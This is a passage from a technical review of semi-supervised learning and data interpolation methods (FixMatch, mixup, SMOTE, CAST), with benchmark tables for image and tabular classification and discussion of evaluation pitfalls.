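*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) does not use mixing. For each unlabelled image, the network predicts a class from a weakly altered copy, flipped or shifted slightly. If the highest probability is at least 95%, training treats that class as the true label, called a pseudo-label. The network then learns to predict the pseudo-label from a strongly altered copy, with changes such as rotation, distorted colours and a blanked-out square. Images with less confident predictions don't contribute to this part of the loss.

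The next table gives percentage errors on CIFAR-10 from the same paper. UDA resembles FixMatch but uses sharpened predictions instead of pseudo-labels. ReMixMatch is a successor to MixMatch that adds strong alterations.

| Method | Mixing | Strong alterations | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | No | Yes | 64.01 | 39.12 | 12.74 |
| Mean teacher | No | No | – | 32.32 | 9.19 |
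| MixMatch | Yes | No | 47.54 | 11.05 | 6.42 |
| UDA | No | Yes | 29.05 | 8.82 | 4.88 |
| ReMixMatch | Yes | Yes | 19.10 | 5.44 | 4.72 |
| FixMatch | No | Yes | 13.81 | 5.07 | 4.26 |

Mixing helped greatly compared with weak alterations alone, but methods with strong alterations did as well or better without it. One exception was CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, where ReMixMatch, which uses mixing, had an error of 44.3% and FixMatch had at least 48.9%. Sohn and colleagues traced this mainly to a part of ReMixMatch that makes the predicted class proportions match those of the labelled images. Adding that part to FixMatch, still without mixing, cut its error to 40.1%.

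They also tried replacing the strong alterations with mixing, but mixed only the inputs and left the pseudo-labels unmixed. With 250 labels, the error was 10.99%, almost the same as MixMatch's 11.05%, so matching MixMatch didn't require soft labels between clusters. By contrast, mixing only the inputs gave no gain in the original mixup experiment, but that experiment had labels for all 50,000 training images. When labels are scarce, mixing may help mainly as a strong perturbation.

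FixMatch depends on alterations that its designers chose because people know they leave an image's class unchanged. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the strong alterations with weak ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. Interpolation doesn't require such knowledge, so it is more attractive for data with no known harmless alterations.

The results support the cluster assumption more than interpolation. With only one labelled image per class, FixMatch reached between 49% and 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the images and the run. When Sohn and colleagues chose typical examples of each class, the median accuracy was 78%. With the most unusual examples, accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. One would expect this if each class had a dense core from which a label could spread. The alterations help to create this structure, though, because they determine which images the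 network learns to treat as alike.

Later methods mostly change how training treats uncertain images. FlexMatch sets a separate confidence threshold for each class, and SoftMatch gives less confident images a smaller weight instead of dropping them. Liu, Fang and colleagues argue in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) that images with moderate confidence often lie near class boundaries, but that many of their pseudo-labels are correct. Recovering such images has had small effects so far. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), doing so lowered FixMatch's average error on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels from 31.6% to 30.6% over three runs. It helped in only one of those runs, and the error with FixMatch alone ranged from 27.7% to 35.4%.

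### Unlabelled images from other classes

Benchmarks for semi-supervised image classification usually take the unlabelled images from the same classes as the labelled ones. Oliver and co-workers found in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) that unlabelled images from other classes can make a classifier worse than one trained without them. The cluster assumption predicts this risk, because a cluster from another class has no correct label among the known classes, yet a method such as FixMatch may still assign it one of theirs.

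*AuxMix* (2022) also reports lower accuracy when the unlabelled images come from other sources. Training on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images alone gave 59.9% accuracy. Adding unlabelled images with FixMatch reduced this to 58.5% when they came from Tiny ImageNet and to 49.2% when they came from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, which match only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

Unlabelled images of pure noise, however, raised FixMatch's accuracy to 65.9%. Noise has no information about where CIFAR-10's classes lie, so this gain can't come from finding their clusters. The baseline was also weak. In Sohn and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with strong alterations on the same number of labelled images reached about 87% accuracy. A semi-supervised method can improve on a poor baseline just by using stronger alterations or longer training. The baseline should therefore have the same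 alterations and amount of training as the semi-supervised method. Training the method with uninformative images as well would show how much of any remaining gain depends on real unlabelled data.

*Scaling Up Semi-supervised Learning with Unconstrained Unlabelled Data* (2023) reports that removing a module called RandMixUp lowered accuracy by 9.21%. But removing it also left random crops and flips as the only augmentation of the labelled images, so the drop can't be attributed to the lack of mixing alone.

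### Pretrained vision models

Many image classifiers now start from a network pretrained on millions of images. In *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared semi-supervised networks with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, which they tuned on labelled images only. On STL-10, a set of photographs 96 pixels wide, the best tuned version of CLIP reached 98.6% accuracy and the best semi-supervised method 94.8%. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the semi-supervised method FixMatch did better than tuned CLIP at every label count. With 250 labels, FixMatch reached 94.9% and CLIP 90.1%. Lv and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's difficulty with low-resolution images. Without tuning, CLIP's accuracy on STL-10 fell from 97.4% to 49.3% when they shrank the images to 16 pixels.

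That comparison changes the network and its pretraining as well as the use of unlabelled images. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) kept the pretrained network the same in each comparison. They used CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and tuned each with LoRA and AdaptFormer, two methods that update few parameters. The table shows average accuracy over six datasets with two label counts each. In self-training, a tuned model labels the unlabelled images and a fresh copy learns from those labels. The ensemble version averages the labels from both networks and both tuning methods.

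| Network and tuning | Labelled only | FixMatch | SoftMatch | Self-training | Ensemble self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 61.2 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 61.5 |

FixMatch did worse than labelled-only tuning in every row. Ensemble self-training did best in every row, but some of its gain probably comes from combining four models, since ordinary self-training showed no consistent benefit. Testing the ensemble without training on the unlabelled images would separate the effect of combining models from the effect of self-training.

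In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used the same six datasets and chose every method's settings by test accuracy. Even with that advantage, FixMatch beat labelled-only training in just four of the 12 combinations of dataset and label count, and SoftMatch in eight. SoftMatch's effect varied widely between datasets. On satellite photographs with one label per class, it raised accuracy from 55.7% to 73.2%. On KITTI, which sorts street scenes into four depth ranges, it lowered accuracy at both label counts. On eye scans graded by severity of disease, it lowered accuracy with 40 labels per class and raised it with 80.

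These differences roughly fit the cluster assumption. Kinds of landscape may well form separate clusters, while depth ranges and stages of disease divide a continuous scale. But no one has measured whether density drops between these classes, and the chosen alterations may also work better on some datasets than on others for other reasons.

Lin and colleagues also had AI agents write their own semi-supervised programs. The best of these beat the best human-designed method in eight of the 12 settings, again with selection by test accuracy. Giving the best programs more unlabelled images generally raised their accuracy, so such images can still help pretrained models. But in a separate test on detecting fish and antelope, agents did about as well without unlabelled images as with them.

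Choosing a method without labels remains difficult. When Lin and colleagues did this for human-designed methods, their choices scored between 1.7 and 42.7 percentage points below the best one. The benefit of unlabelled images shrinks quickly as labels are added. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average gain of 10.9 points with the fewest labels and 0.3 with the most.

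### The cost of soft labels

Findings conflict on whether mixup's soft labels improve calibration. Bouniot and colleagues cite Thulasidasan et al. (2019) among methods that improve calibration through mixup, but found in their own tests that mixup could make it worse, depending on the dataset.

They also cite Wang and co-workers (2023), who observed that mixup can harm calibration when temperature scaling follows training. Temperature scaling multiplies a network's raw scores by one constant, chosen on held-out examples, to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. This corrects a network that is overconfident or underconfident by the same factor everywhere, but a straight ramp between two clusters is wrong by different factors at different points. In the earlier example of two bell curves centred at −2 and 2, the ramp gives the right-hand class probabilities of 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875 at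 x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. To match the true probabilities, the raw scores would need multiplying by 3.9, 3.6 and 3.1, so no single constant corrects all three. A fair test of calibration should therefore compare mixup with ordinary training both before and after temperature scaling.

Soft labels can also reduce accuracy. *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu et al., 2023) attributes the decline after long training, described earlier, to label noise. It defines a mixed label as noisy if the class with the largest share is not the most probable class for the mixed input, and Bouniot et al. build on this definition. Manifold intrusion is one source of such noise.

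How much training is too much depends on the data. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images, Zhang and colleagues found that mixup lowered a 50-layer network's error by 0.2 percentage points after 90 passes through the data and by 1.5 points after 200. A comparison at a single stopping point can therefore miss a benefit or a decline that appears only with more training.

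## Training experiments on tabular data

Tables are a harder test of the cluster assumption than images because there is often no natural way to measure the distance between two rows. Pixels all share one unit, but a row in a medical table may combine an age, a height and a blood group. Suppose one patient is 30 years old and 1.60 m tall, a second is 31 and 2.00 m, and a third is 35 and 1.60 m. With height in metres, the first patient is 1.1 units from the second and 5 units from the third. With height in centimetres, the second patient is 40 units from the first, so the third is nearer. Changing a unit can therefore create or remove a cluster. Rescaling every column to the same spread avoids this, but it gives an irrelevant column as much influence as the one that determines the label.

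Averaging rows causes further problems because categories have no midpoint and columns can depend on one another. Here is an equal blend of two patients:

| | Height (m) | Weight (kg) | Body mass index | Pregnant | Blood group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 1.60 | 50 | 19.5 | Yes | A |
| Second patient | 2.00 | 100 | 25.0 | No | B |
| Equal blend | 1.80 | 75 | 22.3 | Half | Half A, half B |

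No patient could have this record. It describes the patient as half pregnant, which is impossible, and gives an equal mix of blood groups A and B, which isn't the same as blood group AB. Its body mass index is also inconsistent with its height and weight, because someone who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 75 kg has a body mass index of 23.1.

Labels in tables may also depend on thresholds in a few columns, such as an age limit for a treatment. The label then changes abruptly at the threshold, whether or not data are sparse there.

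### Irregular labels and irrelevant columns

Decision trees suit such labels because they repeatedly split the data by whether one column is above or below a threshold. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared four kinds of neural network with methods that combine many trees. They used 45 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows each and tried about 400 settings per model on each dataset. The tree-based models performed better no matter how many settings were tried. To find out why, the researchers altered the classification datasets in several ways and measured how each model's accuracy changed.

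In one test, they smoothed the training labels and left the test labels alone. Each training label became a weighted average of the labels around it:

smoothed label at x = Σ K(x, xⱼ) yⱼ / Σ K(x, xⱼ)

The weight K shrinks as the distance between rows grows. Because this kind of smoothing works poorly with many columns, the experiment used only the five most important. A little smoothing clearly reduced the accuracy of the tree-based models but barely affected the neural networks. The original labels must therefore have contained real, irregular patterns that the trees had learned and the networks had mostly missed. On a dataset about electricity prices, using only the two most important columns and default settings, a random forest had 85% accuracy and a neural network 80%. The forest had learned sharp changes along the date column that the network missed.

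Mixup also smooths labels, so it could remove such patterns from the training data. This may do little harm to a network that wouldn't have learned them anyway.

Another test looked at the effect of irrelevant columns. Removing the less important half of the columns hardly changed the accuracy of boosted trees, and trees trained only on that half did poorly. Removing it also narrowed the gap between simple neural networks and trees, while adding columns of random noise widened the gap.

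Irrelevant columns also hide clusters. Suppose two clusters are 4 units apart along one column, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The typical distance between two rows is 1.4 within a cluster and 4.2 between clusters. With 50 added columns of noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, these distances become 10.1 and 10.9. A distance-based method can then barely tell the clusters apart, although a single threshold on the first column still separates them almost perfectly.

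Grinsztajn and colleagues also rotated the data at random, so that each new column was a weighted sum of all the old ones. This moved the neural networks ahead of the trees. A rotation leaves every distance between rows unchanged, so it preserves the clusters and the gaps between them. The trees must therefore have lost information in the individual columns, which the cluster assumption doesn't use. Mixup doesn't use it either, because averaging two rows and then rotating the result gives the same point as rotating them first and then averaging.

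The benchmark may understate how often classes in tabular data have a clear gap between them, because it excludes datasets on which logistic regression scored within 5% of both a neural network and boosted trees. Logistic regression separates classes with a linear boundary, which often works well when the classes are far apart.

### SMOTE and rare classes

SMOTE (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) is the best-known interpolation method for tables. It adds rows to a rare class, such as fraudulent payments among ordinary ones. It takes a row from the rare class, picks one of the five nearest rows of the same class, and creates a new row at a random point on the line between them. Both original rows belong to the rare class, so the new row gets that label rather than a soft one.

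SMOTE pairs neighbours of the same class, so most of the lines it draws between them should stay within a cluster. If rare rows are scattered among common ones, new rows can still land in the common class's region. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this by Hassanat and co-workers, who hide some of the common rows, run SMOTE on the rest, and count the new rows whose nearest original neighbour is a hidden common row. It also cites a proof by Sakho and co-workers (2026) that the density of SMOTE's new rows falls to zero at the edge of the region the rare class occupies. SMOTE therefore puts few new rows next to empty regions, so any benefit is unlikely to come from filling them.

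*To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) tested SMOTE with seven classifiers on 73 datasets, choosing settings on separate validation data. The next table gives the average AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random row from the rare class higher than a random row from the common class. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are modern forms of boosted trees.

| Classifier | Original data | Rare rows duplicated | SMOTE |
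|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Support vector machine | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| AdaBoost | 0.837 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| LightGBM | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.880 |
| CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.887 |

SMOTE greatly improved the neural network, but nearly all of that gain came from having more rows from the rare class. Duplicating existing rows raised the AUC by 0.124, and interpolating between them added only 0.007. The single decision tree improved with interpolation but not with duplication. CatBoost had the highest AUC without any added rows.

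When Elor and Averbuch-Elor instead chose the SMOTE settings that performed best on the test data, SMOTE appeared to improve every classifier considerably. Many earlier studies had chosen settings this way, which helps explain their more favourable results. The comparisons of k-mixup and local mixup described earlier have the same weakness.

Much of SMOTE's apparent benefit comes from making a classifier predict the rare class more often. Lowering the probability threshold for predicting that class has the same effect without adding rows. Elor and Averbuch-Elor compared the two approaches using F1, a score that rewards finding rare rows without too many false alarms. CatBoost's F1 was 0.444 with the usual 50% threshold, 0.529 with SMOTE and 0.532 with a tuned threshold. The neural network was an exception because SMOTE raised its F1 from 0.188 to 0.411, while tuning the threshold raised it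 only to 0.303.

Intharah and colleagues found the same pattern in their own benchmark. SMOTE outperformed leaving the data unchanged in 83.5% of the combinations of dataset and classifier when measured by the G-mean, which combines the accuracies on the two classes and depends on the threshold. The share was 49.7% by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and only 34.3% by another ranking score that focuses on the rare class.

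SMOTE also distorts predicted probabilities. Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients and SMOTE raises its share of the training data to half. If the synthetic cases follow the same distribution as the real cases, the odds of disease in the training data are 19 times too high for every type of patient. A model that fits these data well predicts a 68% risk for a patient whose true risk is 10%. In the benchmark, SMOTE increased the squared error of the predicted probabilities in 470 of 636 comparisons.

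Published results for SMOTE can also be too good because researchers create the new rows before splitting the data into training and test sets. A new training row can then lie on a line that ends at a test row, which gives the model information about the test set. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample that 37% of the papers applying SMOTE make this mistake. In more than 20 studies that predicted premature birth, near-perfect scores fell sharply when Vandewiele and co-workers split the data first.

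### Mixup on 40 datasets

In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) tested mixup as one of 13 regularisers, techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. For each of 40 datasets, they searched for the combination that gave a plain nine-layer network the highest accuracy on validation data. The resulting networks beat XGBoost on 26 datasets, lost on 12 and tied on two.

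The search could combine mixup with several other techniques or leave it out, so this result doesn't show that mixup was responsible. A few of the datasets were images or board-game positions in table form. Kadra and colleagues also trained the network with each regulariser alone. The following table counts the datasets on which each of three regularisers changed the network's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each class. On tables, CutMix copies some values from another row, and cutout blanks some values without combining rows.

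| Regulariser used alone | Better than the plain network | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 29 | 3 | 8 |
| CutMix | 32 | 3 | 5 |
| Cutout | 28 | 1 | 11 |

Mixup usually helped, but its median gain was only 0.8 percentage points. CutMix beat mixup on 25 datasets and lost on 13. Cutout beat mixup about as often as it lost (18 datasets to 20), even though it blanks values instead of averaging rows and so puts no soft labels between clusters. Similarly, cutout achieved most of CutMix's gain in segmentation.

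The difference was sometimes large. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, balanced accuracy was 78.1% for the plain network, 74.1% with mixup, 85.8% with CutMix and 85.7% with cutout. Kadra and colleagues used a single split of each dataset into training, validation and test rows, so some of the smaller differences are probably chance. Mixup's results were also uneven on the five small UCI datasets in the k-mixup experiments.

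### Swapping values instead of averaging them

In *ExcelFormer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) illustrate their objection to mixup with a therapy that suits neither a 10-year-old nor a 70-year-old. Blending the two equally causes manifold intrusion in a single column, because it creates a 40-year-old labelled "unsuitable" when a real 40-year-old might benefit from the therapy.

They propose two replacements that swap numbers between rows instead of averaging them. The first, Feat-Mix, takes some columns from one row and the rest from another, and weights the two labels by how informative the columns are. If age accounts for 60% of the total importance and three other columns share the rest, a new row that takes only its age from the first patient gets 60% of its label from that patient, rather than the 25% it would get from counting columns. In the therapy example, every new row has an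 age of 10 or 70, so the label "unsuitable" remains plausible. Feat-Mix can still produce impossible combinations, such as "pregnant" from one patient and "male" from another.

The second method, Hid-Mix, works inside the network, after the network has turned each column into a list of 256 numbers. It swaps numbers between two rows, at the same randomly chosen positions in every column's list, and weights the rows' labels by the share of positions that come from each row.

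Chen and colleagues compared these methods on their own network, ExcelFormer, and on an earlier one, FT-Transformer. The table shows each method's average rank among the five options, where 1 is best.

| Method | FT-Transformer | ExcelFormer |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 3.28 | 3.68 |
| Mixup | 3.80 | 3.46 |
| CutMix | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Feat-Mix | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| Hid-Mix | 2.24 | 2.36 |

Mixup did worse than no mixing on one network and slightly better on the other, whereas all three swapping methods ranked ahead of both mixup and no mixing. Average ranks don't show the size of the differences, and the ranks varied widely between datasets. Still, CutMix also beat mixup in Kadra and colleagues' experiments, so in both studies copying real values worked better on tables than averaging them. The results are less consistent on whether mixup improves on ordinary training. Kadra and colleagues got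 better results for mixup, possibly because they adjusted the strength of mixing for each dataset and studied only classification.

### Mixing rows with similar labels

*Contrastive Mixup* (Darabi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2021) avoids impossible records by using a network to turn each row into a shorter list of numbers and interpolating between those lists. It mixes only rows of the same class and trains the network to give the mixed rows similar representations. It also uses unlabelled rows, by giving them labels spread from similar labelled rows. Darabi and colleagues report that the method works on public tables and clinical data with few labels. Like SMOTE, it doesn't create soft labels between classes, so its success isn't evidence that labels change gradually across voids.

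Regression tasks have no classes, so there is no decision boundary to place in a low-density region. Averaging two rows and their target values is correct only if the target changes linearly between them. *C-Mixup* (2022) makes rows with similar target values more likely to be mixed, and reports better predictions on ordinary test data and on data from a different distribution. Mixing can therefore help for reasons unrelated to low-density separation.

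However, similar targets don't guarantee a correct blend. Suppose fields yield 1 tonne of grain at an average temperature of 10°C, 5 tonnes at 22.5°C and 1 tonne at 35°C. The coldest and hottest fields have the same yield, so C-Mixup would favour pairing them, but their midpoint would get a target of 1 tonne instead of 5. The paper leaves the relation between C-Mixup and manifold intrusion to future work.

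### Unlabelled rows

Self-training also uses unlabelled rows, usually by adding only the model's most confident predictions to the training data. If a confident prediction is wrong, the model then trains on a wrong label. *CAST* (2023), short for "cluster-aware self-training", applies the cluster assumption to this problem by lowering the confidence of predictions in low-density regions. This makes a row between two clusters less likely to become a training example.

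The paper tested two ways of estimating density on four datasets about death within six months, diabetes, ozone levels and choice of contraceptive. With XGBoost, FT-Transformer and a simple neural network, every version of CAST scored higher than the same model without self-training. The starting scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and the gains ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. These gains include the effect of self-training as well as that of the density adjustment.

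CAST can help only if the clusters match the classes. According to the causal argument described earlier, unlabelled data should help when the label causes the features, but not when the features cause the label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) bases this argument on the assumption that the process turning a cause into an effect is unrelated to how common each cause is. For example, suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns more than 40,000 a year. Applicants' incomes may form two clusters, but these contain no information about the cut-off, because the bank could move it to 30,000 without changing anyone's income.

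With handwritten digits, by contrast, the label causes the features: a person decides to write a 7, and that decision determines the shape on the page. Each class then produces its own pattern of inputs. With two classes A and B,

p(x) = p(A) × p(x|A) + p(B) × p(x|B)

Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of p(x), which may reveal the two patterns. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the cluster assumption and low-density separation both describe links between p(x) and p(y|x).

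To test the prediction, they re-examined results from three earlier studies. They sorted the datasets into those where the features mainly cause the label, those where at least one feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, and those that were unclear.

| Earlier results | Features mainly cause the label | Label causes a feature, or both share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 8 datasets from the 2006 benchmark, 100 labels | 1 dataset, no significant gain | Gains on most datasets |
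| 26 UCI datasets, self-training with six classifiers | 3 datasets, no significant gain | Gains on several datasets |
| 31 regression datasets | 9 datasets, usually little gain (p = 0.65) | Gains on all 7 datasets (p = 0.016) |

The results fit the prediction but are too few to confirm it. Only four classification datasets had features that mainly cause the label. In the regression comparison, 0.016 is the smallest p-value the test can produce with seven datasets. The lack of a significant gain on nine datasets doesn't rule out a modest one. Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective, although they sorted the regression datasets before analysing the results. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes the comparison as corroborating the prediction and cites similar findings in language processing.

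A table may contain both kinds of feature, such as age and smoking habits alongside blood tests for a disease. Clusters in the blood test results are more likely to correspond to sick and healthy people than clusters in age or smoking habits.

### Pretrained tabular models

Tree-based models no longer have the clear lead that Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets, takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. According to Intharah and colleagues, TabPFN's developers reported in 2025 that it outperformed all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, including a group of strong models tuned for four hours.

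Intharah and colleagues ran a more recent version, TabPFN-3.5, on 38 tasks with a rare class, with and without SMOTE. Without SMOTE, its AUC exceeded those of a random forest and boosted trees by a median of 0.014 to 0.028. Adding SMOTE's rows lowered TabPFN's AUC by a median of 0.017 and made its predicted probabilities less accurate. They ran each model with only one configuration, so tuning could change the ranking. They also tested only interpolation within the rare class, and mixing between classes might have a different effect.

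For tasks with two classes, adjusting the threshold seems to be the better choice for these models. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McDowell and co-workers in which adjusting the threshold for TabPFN-2.5 handled rare classes better than removing common rows, duplicating rare ones or creating artificial ones, because the model's probabilities were already well calibrated.

Tests with other strong models mostly gave similar results. Sakho and co-workers compared ten ways of rebalancing the classes, including methods that generate new rows with neural networks, on 13 datasets. On most of the datasets, boosted trees, tuned random forests or logistic regression did about as well without rebalancing. R. Liu and Luo (2026) compared more than 40 methods on 57 datasets and found that none was best throughout. SMOTE and other resampling methods were more competitive on tasks with several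 classes than on those with two.
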